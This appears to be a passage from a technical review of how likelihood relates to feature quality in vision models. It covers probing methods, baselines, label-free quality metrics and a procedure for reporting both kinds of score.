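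After this point, Chen, Liu and colleagues report only accuracy. Replacing the tokenizer with principal component analysis (PCA), which keeps only the directions in which small image patches vary most, raised accuracy to 65.1%. Accuracy depended mainly on the number of values the tokenizer keeps for each patch, and was highest with 16 or 32, far fewer than the 768 in the original patch. A model that added noise directly to the 768 pixel values reached only 23.6%.

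Chen, Liu and colleagues then removed several other elements of diffusion models, such as predicting the noise instead of the clean image, and ended at 64.5% accuracy. Training with a single noise level instead of many lowered this by only three points, to 61.5%. The resulting model is neither a density model nor a generator, because a single noise level supplies only one term of the likelihood bound and no path from pure noise to an image. They conclude that the learned features come mainly from denoising, not from modelling the whole diffusion process.

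With a larger encoder and four times as much training, the final model reached 75.0%, close to the 75.8% of a masked autoencoder of the same size. MoCo v3, which learns by comparing different views of the same image, reached 77.6%.

None of these steps includes a reported likelihood. Changing the tokenizer also changes the data that the diffusion model describes, so likelihoods from before and after the change would not be comparable. The same problem prevents comparing the losses of token models with different grids. The experiment distinguishes feature quality from sample quality, and only the single-noise-level result bears directly on density estimation.

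### Good features as a target for generation

Good features might help a model learn to generate, even if generative training does not guarantee them. Developers have tried this in two ways. In representation alignment, the diffusion model trains with an extra loss that pulls its hidden activations towards those of a strong pretrained encoder, such as DINOv2. In feature-space generation, the diffusion model learns the distribution of an encoder's features instead of pixels, and a decoder turns the generated features into an image.

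Alignment does help. In the comparison by Yao and colleagues, REPA, the best-known alignment method, reached an FID of 1.42 on ImageNet after 800 epochs, while SiT, the model it builds on, reached 2.06 after 1,400. Part of the gap may come from sampling, because the REPA result uses an extra adjustment that the SiT result lacks. The tokenizer experiment gives similar evidence. Removing the perceptual loss was the only step that worsened both FID and probe accuracy, and it took features learned from labels out of the compressed images.

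*What Matters for Representation Alignment: Global Information or Spatial Structure?* (Singh et al., 2026) reports that an encoder's spatial structure predicts its value as an alignment target better than its linear probe accuracy does. Spatial structure here means how the features of different patches of an image relate to one another. Across candidate encoders, probe accuracy correlates only weakly with the quality of the generated images, with $|r|$ below 0.38, while measures of spatial structure reach $|r|$ above 0.85. Probe accuracy therefore accounts for less than 15% of the variation in generation quality, and spatial structure for more than 70%.

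The usual probe cannot detect spatial structure, because it averages the features over all positions. Randomly shuffling an encoder's patch features among the positions in each image would not change the average, so the probe's accuracy would stay the same. But a diffusion model that learned from the shuffled features would get no help in placing a dog's head next to its neck.

How well a decoder can reconstruct images from an encoder's features does not predict generation quality either. Scrambling the features with an invertible function does not make reconstruction worse, because the decoder can undo it, but the diffusion model then has to learn the scrambled distribution, which may be much harder.

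## How representation quality is measured without likelihood

Held-out likelihood is an unreliable measure of feature quality, so researchers usually test the features directly. But in these tests, the choice of classifier, layer or checkpoint can change which of two models scores higher, and even raw pixels or an untrained network can score well.

### What each test assumes

k-NN relies on nearby features, and a linear probe uses flat boundaries. A multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network with at least one hidden layer, can also draw curved boundaries, so it can use information that a linear probe misses. Fine-tuning changes the encoder itself, so its result depends partly on how well the network learns from the new labels.

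Most probes get a single feature vector per image. A vision Transformer, however, computes one vector for every patch of the image and often an extra one, the class token, that summarises the whole. Experimenters usually take the class token or average the patches. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) argues that this underrates masked, autoregressive and diffusion models, which spread useful information over the patches. An attentive probe learns which patches to use. The version proposed there works as follows:

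1. The probe has $M$ learned query vectors, each as long as a patch vector.
2. For each query, it takes the dot product with every patch vector and converts the results into positive weights that sum to 1.
3. It multiplies the patch vectors by a learned matrix and averages them with those weights.
4. It joins the $M$ averages into one vector and passes it to a linear classifier.

With 768 features per patch and 16 queries, step 2 uses 12,288 parameters. A standard attention design also learns a 768 × 768 matrix in this step and uses 590,592. To keep probe size from affecting the ranking, *Latent Video Prediction for World Modeling* (2026) gives every video encoder the same attentive probe of about 15.9 million parameters, roughly 5% of the encoder's size. A fixed probe may still suit one encoder's features better than another's.

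Marks, Knott and colleagues (2024), in *A Closer Look at Benchmarking Self-Supervised Pre-training with Image Classification*, measured how closely these tests agree. They ranked 26 image encoders, all pretrained on ImageNet without labels, by each test on ImageNet and eleven other datasets. Linear probes and k-NN gave almost the same ranking on ImageNet (rank correlation 0.99). These two tests were also the best predictors of results on the other datasets, with average correlations of 0.85 and 0.84.

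Fine-tuning on all of ImageNet predicted results on new datasets less well. When the new datasets had different categories, its ranking correlated at 0.62 with the k-NN ranking on those datasets, compared with 0.96 for k-NN on ImageNet. For users who plan to fine-tune on their own data, the best predictor was fine-tuning on only 10% of the ImageNet labels.

Linear probes and k-NN agree almost perfectly only after normalisation, which rescales every feature to the same mean and spread. Without it, a few features with large values can dominate the distances between images. Normalisation made no difference for DINO but substantially raised accuracy for some other encoders, including MaskFeat, which learns by predicting image descriptors for hidden patches. Two studies of the same encoders could therefore rank them differently if only one normalised the features.

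### Generative training or the backbone?

Encoders trained to reconstruct hidden parts of an image often do better after fine-tuning than expected from their linear-probe accuracy. A common explanation is that generative training produces strong features that are not linearly separable, while discriminative training, which teaches a network to tell images apart or match views of the same image, produces separable ones.

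Marks and colleagues found the same gap but attributed it mainly to the backbone, the encoder's network architecture. Many generative encoders are vision Transformers, while many older discriminative ones are ResNets, a type of convolutional network. For DINO and MoCo v3, two discriminative methods available with both backbones, the Transformer version had higher fine-tuning accuracy relative to its linear-probe accuracy than the ResNet version.

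This shows that the backbone affects the gap. The training method may also matter, because the direct comparison covers only two methods and both are discriminative. The generative methods in the study, such as masked autoencoders, don't give a likelihood for whole images either, so the result is little evidence about density models.

*CoRe* (Sui, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares two image encoders with the same architecture but different training. Both are 12-layer vision Transformers trained on the same 12 million captioned images. The control learned only to match images with captions. The CoRe encoder learned this together with image and text generation, with the generator working directly on the encoder's features.

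On ImageNet, a linear probe on the pooled features gave 73.5% for CoRe and 72.3% for the control, so generative training did not lower accuracy. The results were different for tasks that require a prediction for every pixel. Segmentation on ADE20K, a dataset of photographs with a category label for each pixel, is scored by the overlap between predicted and true regions, averaged over categories. Depth estimation on NYU, a dataset of indoor scenes, is scored by the share of pixels whose predicted depth is close to the true depth.

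| Probe on frozen features | Segmentation, control | Segmentation, CoRe | Depth, control | Depth, CoRe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 30.2 | 24.7 | 57.0 | 58.5 |
| MLP | 35.6 | 34.1 | 57.8 | 61.0 |
| Attentive | 41.2 | 42.4 | 72.7 | 74.2 |

On segmentation, CoRe trails by 5.5 points with a linear probe and 1.5 points with an MLP, but leads by 1.2 points with an attentive probe. On depth, it leads with every probe. Sui and colleagues distinguish between the information that features retain and how the features organise it. According to them, generative training made the features keep more detail but left the segmentation labels harder to extract with a linear map.

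The reversal on segmentation is smaller than the original deficit. Sui and colleagues averaged the MLP and attentive results over three runs of the probe, which does not show how much the scores would vary between separately trained encoders. But the linear deficit is large enough to take seriously, and the backbone cannot explain it because the two encoders have the same architecture. Which ranking matters depends on how the features will be used. For someone who can use only a linear classifier, the control is the better choice for segmentation, even if CoRe's features contain more information.

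### Choosing the layer

Probing the wrong layer can make a good encoder look poor, as it did for image GPT and the plankton diffusion model. *Conditional Predictive Sufficient Statistics for Visual Representation Learning* (Hong, 2026) shows how large the effect can be even in a network with six blocks. The network divides an image into patches and uses a single linear layer to turn each patch's pixels into a vector, called an embedding. At each position it predicts the direction of the next patch's embedding. A second version predicts the next patch's pixels instead. Hong trained a linear probe on every block and, for comparison, on raw pixels.

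| Input to the linear classifier | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 91.6% | 32.1% |
| Embedding prediction, best block | 87.3% (block 2) | 32.2% (block 3) |
| Embedding prediction, output | 77.2% | 28.2% |
| Pixel prediction, best block | 89.6% (block 2) | 33.4% (output) |
| Pixel prediction, output | 87.1% | 33.4% |

The output of the embedding model has to resemble a simple function of a few pixels. Hong argues that the middle blocks gather information about the whole image to make the prediction, and that the last blocks then discard much of that information. Probing only the output would underrate the embedding model by ten points on MNIST, but would make no difference for the pixel model on CIFAR-10. A fixed rule such as "use the last layer" therefore favours some models over others. Yan and colleagues avoided this by searching over layers for each of their next-pixel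 models.

Choosing the best layer requires separate validation images. Hong instead reports the highest test accuracy among the seven layers, which slightly inflates the best-block figures because the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high. This bias is too small to explain a ten-point difference, although each figure comes from a single run.

Up to a scale factor and an additive constant, Hong's training loss also equals the negative log-likelihood of the next embedding's direction under a von Mises–Fisher distribution (roughly a Gaussian on a sphere). The model can reach the lowest possible loss by giving every patch the same embedding, which makes the next direction fully predictable.

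Training normally avoids this solution by treating the target embedding as fixed while it updates the prediction. When Hong removed this safeguard, the loss became perfect but the best MNIST probe accuracy fell from 87.3% to 60.0%. Training the network to predict the current patch instead of the next one also gave a perfect loss, with a best probe accuracy of 50.1%. A model that computes its own targets can therefore reach the best possible likelihood with poor features.

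### Baselines for probe accuracy

An accuracy of 87.3% on handwritten digits is poor, because a linear classifier on the raw pixels gets 91.6%. On CIFAR-10, the best probes for Hong's four training objectives get between 31.2% and 33.4%, compared with 32.1% for pixels. The runs lasted only 16 epochs, and the pixel baseline shows that ranking the objectives by these scores would mostly reflect noise.

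A second baseline is an untrained encoder, which shows how much probe accuracy is possible without training. A wide network with random weights computes many nonlinear functions of its input, and a weighted sum of enough such functions can approximate almost any smooth target. Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) use this fact in *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* to argue that high probe accuracy alone is weak evidence that training taught the network anything about the probed property.

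One study used 20,000 artificial scenes in two visual styles to test how well a linear probe could predict the positions of four people and two animals from the features of DINOv3, a large pretrained image encoder. The score was $R^2$, the share of the variation in position that the probe explains. DINOv3 scored 0.88. An untrained copy scored 0.33 when both probes used the same fixed regularisation (the penalty on large probe weights), but 0.66 when cross-validation chose the regularisation for the untrained copy. A poorly tuned baseline can therefore greatly exaggerate the benefit of training.

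Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that probe accuracy is neither sufficient nor necessary evidence for a linear representation. A probe may succeed using a tiny part of the features. A linear probe can also fail even though each property has its own direction, because a network may store more properties than it has dimensions, in overlapping directions.

To measure how much of the representation a set of properties $z$ accounts for, they reverse the probe and predict the features $f$ from $z$:

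$$R^2_{\text{rev}} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - Wz(x) - \mu\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\|f(x) - \mathbb{E}f\|^2}$$

Here $W$ and $\mu$ are the best linear fit. Suppose an encoder has 768 independent features with equal variance, and one of them is exactly the size of an object. An ordinary probe can predict size perfectly, with an $R^2$ of 1, but the reverse $R^2$ is 1/768, or 0.0013. No single property could score higher with these features, so Kutluozen and colleagues also divide the reverse $R^2$ by the largest value the spread of the features allows. For one of the two styles, the object positions reached 35% of that maximum in DINOv3 and 5% in the untrained copy.

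This is a stricter standard than most users of features need. Image classification requires only that a classifier can predict the label from the features, even if the label explains little of their variation. On two benchmarks of simple objects, the pretrained encoder predicted the objects' properties better than its untrained copy but had a lower reverse $R^2$. Within the DINOv3 family, the larger encoders also predicted positions better, but positions explained a smaller share of the variation in their features.

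In their third test, which is more relevant to practical use, they trained the probe on scenes in one style and tested it on the other. The average correlation between predicted and true positions fell from 0.91 to 0.65 for DINOv3, and from 0.51 to 0.23 for the untrained copy. Accuracy measured on one dataset can therefore overstate how well the same probe would work elsewhere.

### Measures that need no labels

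All of these tests need labels, which are expensive in fields such as medicine. Several measures try to judge features from their geometry alone. The best known is RankMe, from Garrido, Balestriero and colleagues (2022), in *RankMe*. It estimates how many directions the features really use. The program collects the features of about 25,600 images in a matrix, finds its singular values $\sigma_k$, which measure the strength of each direction, and computes

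$$\text{RankMe} = \exp\Big(-\sum_k p_k\ln p_k\Big), \qquad p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j\sigma_j}$$

RankMe is 4 if four feature directions are equally strong, but 1.18 if one has 97% of the total strength and the other three have 1% each. A low value indicates dimensional collapse, in which the features vary along only a few directions. Garrido and colleagues tested 110 encoders trained by five methods and found that, within one method, higher rank usually went with higher probe accuracy. They regard high rank as necessary but not sufficient for high accuracy, and advise against using rank to compare different methods.

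Another measure is the intrinsic dimension, the number of coordinates needed to describe the surface on which the features lie. One estimator finds the distances $r_1$ and $r_2$ from each of $N$ images to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours and computes

$$\hat d = \frac{N}{\sum_i \ln\big(r_2(i)/r_1(i)\big)}$$

If the second neighbour is typically about 10% farther away than the first, the average logarithm of the ratio of their distances is about 0.1, and the estimate is about 10 dimensions. Lower estimates are supposed to be better.

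*A Comparative Study of Label-free Representation Quality Metrics in Deep Learning* (Arputharaj, Jönsson and Eilertsen, 2026) compared seven label-free measures with the accuracy of 260 vision models. The table gives the rank correlations with accuracy for RankMe and intrinsic dimension. If these measures were useful, the correlation would be close to 1 for RankMe and close to −1 for intrinsic dimension.

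| Dataset | RankMe, linear probe | RankMe, k-NN | Intrinsic dimension, linear probe | Intrinsic dimension, k-NN |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 (objects) | 0.24 | 0.34 | −0.60 | −0.55 |
| ImageNet (objects) | 0.22 | 0.37 | −0.63 | −0.67 |
| Food-101 (dishes) | 0.38 | 0.47 | −0.37 | −0.37 |
| Flowers-102 (flower species) | 0.09 | 0.31 | −0.76 | −0.69 |
| Places-365 (scenes) | 0.46 | 0.54 | −0.18 | −0.21 |
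| EuroSAT (satellite images) | 0.42 | 0.56 | −0.21 | −0.25 |

Intrinsic dimension is the most reliable of the seven measures, but it is weak on scenes and satellite images, and all seven depend on the architecture and training method. The weak results for RankMe do not contradict those of Garrido and colleagues, because the 260 models come from many methods and Arputharaj and colleagues computed RankMe on the encoder's features. Garrido and colleagues used the output of an extra network that developers discard after training.

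Some correlations with accuracy come from the probe used to measure it. On CIFAR-100, the ratio of the largest to the smallest singular value correlated at 0.33 with linear-probe accuracy but at only 0.04 with k-NN accuracy. Arputharaj and colleagues attribute the 0.33 correlation to their method of solving for the linear probe's weights, which is sensitive to that ratio.

Another approach uses clustering. Xu, Lowe and Trappenberg (2024), in *Label-free Monitoring of Self-Supervised Learning Progress*, compressed each image's features to three numbers and grouped the images twice with k-means, using twice as many clusters the second time. Clustering agreement is the information shared by the two groupings, corrected for chance. The idea is that well-separated classes should appear in both. The method still needs some knowledge of the labels, because the first grouping uses as many clusters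 as there are classes.

Clustering agreement was measured every 20 epochs and compared with linear-probe accuracy. For SimCLR, which trains an encoder to match two altered copies of an image and separate them from other images, the correlations were 0.71 on CIFAR-10 and 0.76 on CIFAR-100. For SimSiam, which matches the copies without comparing them with other images, they were 0.00 and −0.62. A developer who used clustering agreement to choose checkpoints from a SimSiam run on CIFAR-100 would therefore tend to pick the worse ones.

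Even within one method, features can get worse while label-free signals improve. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) trained encoders on artificial images generated from three known numbers, two for shape and one for energy. Training used a simplified version of *LeJEPA* (2025), which makes the features of two views of an image agree and pushes the features of all images towards a Gaussian with equal spread in every direction. Linear probes measured how well each checkpoint's features predicted the three numbers.

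In nine of ten runs, the predictions improved and then suddenly got worse, while the training loss kept falling and RankMe rose. In all nine, the checkpoint with the lowest loss and the one with the highest RankMe both came after the decline had started. Their $R^2$ was typically 0.21 lower than the best checkpoint's, the same gap as for the last checkpoint.

Masked autoencoders trained on the same images did not show this decline, and Kakati used small encoders and a single image generator, so the failure may be rare in practice. It is still a serious concern because nobody knows the true factors of real images, and without labels the decline would have looked like an improvement.

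Low effective rank does not always mean poor features. Removing the safeguard in Hong's experiment cut the effective rank of the patch embeddings from 21.0 to 2.1 on CIFAR-10, but the best probe accuracy was 32.7%, about the same as the ordinary model's 32.2%. Both accuracies are close to the pixel baseline, so this is a weak test of how well rank predicts probe accuracy.

### Reading a density from an encoder

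Balestriero, Ballas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gaussian Embeddings* that many good features contain a density, even though the encoder was not trained to estimate one. They study joint-embedding predictive architectures (JEPAs), a family that includes LeJEPA and, by their classification, DINOv2. A JEPA learns to predict the features of one view of an image from those of another, and a second loss term stops it from giving all images the same features. It has no decoder and computes no likelihood.

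The argument is easiest to follow in one dimension. Suppose 90% of the data lie evenly between 0 and 1, and 10% lie evenly between 1 and 2. An encoder that spreads its outputs evenly over an interval of length 1 must map the first group to a length of 0.9 and the second to a length of 0.1. Its slope is then 0.9 in the first region and 0.1 in the second, which are exactly the densities of the data.

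For images, the slope becomes the Jacobian $J_f(x)$, the matrix of derivatives of every feature with respect to every pixel value, and its singular values $\sigma_k$ measure how much the encoder stretches the input in different directions. In many dimensions, a Gaussian is nearly uniform over a sphere, so a similar argument applies to encoders with Gaussian features. The resulting estimate, up to a constant, is

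$$\text{JEPA-SCORE}(x) = \sum_k \ln \sigma_k\big(J_f(x)\big)$$

On artificial data with a known density, the score's correlation with the true log-density ranged from 0.64 to 0.94, depending on the number of dimensions and samples. On real photographs, where the true density is unknown, Balestriero and colleagues could only check whether the results were plausible. The images scored as most and least typical of an ImageNet class were similar across several pretrained encoders, including DINOv2, and galaxy images scored much lower than ImageNet photographs.

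The score ranks images but is not a held-out NLL. The constant is unknown, so the score cannot be converted to bits per dimension or compared with a VAE's likelihood. The theorem also assumes that training has reached its optimum, and it does not determine how probability is divided among images that share the same features. *LeCellModel* (2026), which applies the score to gene activity in single cells, therefore treats it as a relative density.

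The size of the Jacobian is another obstacle. For a 224 × 224 colour image and 768 features, it has about 116 million entries. *Beyond Generative Priors* (2026) describes exact computation as demanding in realistic settings, and *LeCellModel* estimates that a Transformer with over 100 million parameters would need about 2,000 times as much computation per cell as its own small network.

Balestriero and colleagues compare the score with density, not probe accuracy, so their results do not show that encoders with a more accurate density have better features. *LeJEPA* connects the feature distribution to probe accuracy by proving that an isotropic Gaussian is the best distribution for linear and nonlinear probes when the downstream task is unknown. But the proof concerns how the features are distributed, not what they describe. Kakati's encoders had the same Gaussian target and still became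 worse at representing the factors behind the images.

### A procedure for reporting both scores

A study that wants to compare density estimation with representation quality can avoid most of these problems by reporting the following:

1. Save checkpoints throughout training. Choose one by NLL and another by probe accuracy, using validation images for both, and report both scores at both checkpoints. Neither the test images nor a label-free signal such as RankMe should decide which checkpoint to use.
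2. Report the NLL on test images, with its units, the format of the data and whether the figure is exact or a bound. For a VAE, add the rate and distortion. If the decoder is Gaussian, refit its variance on separate images to see whether a poor NLL comes from the variance alone.
3. Train several probes on the frozen features, at least a linear one, k-NN and a nonlinear one, and add an attentive probe if the encoder outputs patch vectors. Choose the layer on validation images, normalise the features and give every encoder the same tuning budget. *CRS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for medical image encoders, uses logistic regression as its main probe, a two-layer MLP and 5-NN as checks, and five random seeds. *Self-Distillation of Hidden Layers for Masked Self-Supervised Representation Learning* (2026) evaluates two linear and two attentive probes, so readers can see whether a ranking survives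 a change of probe.
4. Train the same probes on the raw input. If the encoder does not beat them, as on MNIST in Hong's experiment, a high accuracy shows only that the task is easy.
5. Train the same probes on an untrained copy of the encoder, with the same search over layers and regularisation. If the trained encoder beats the raw input but not its untrained copy, the architecture produced the gain and training added nothing that the probe could use.
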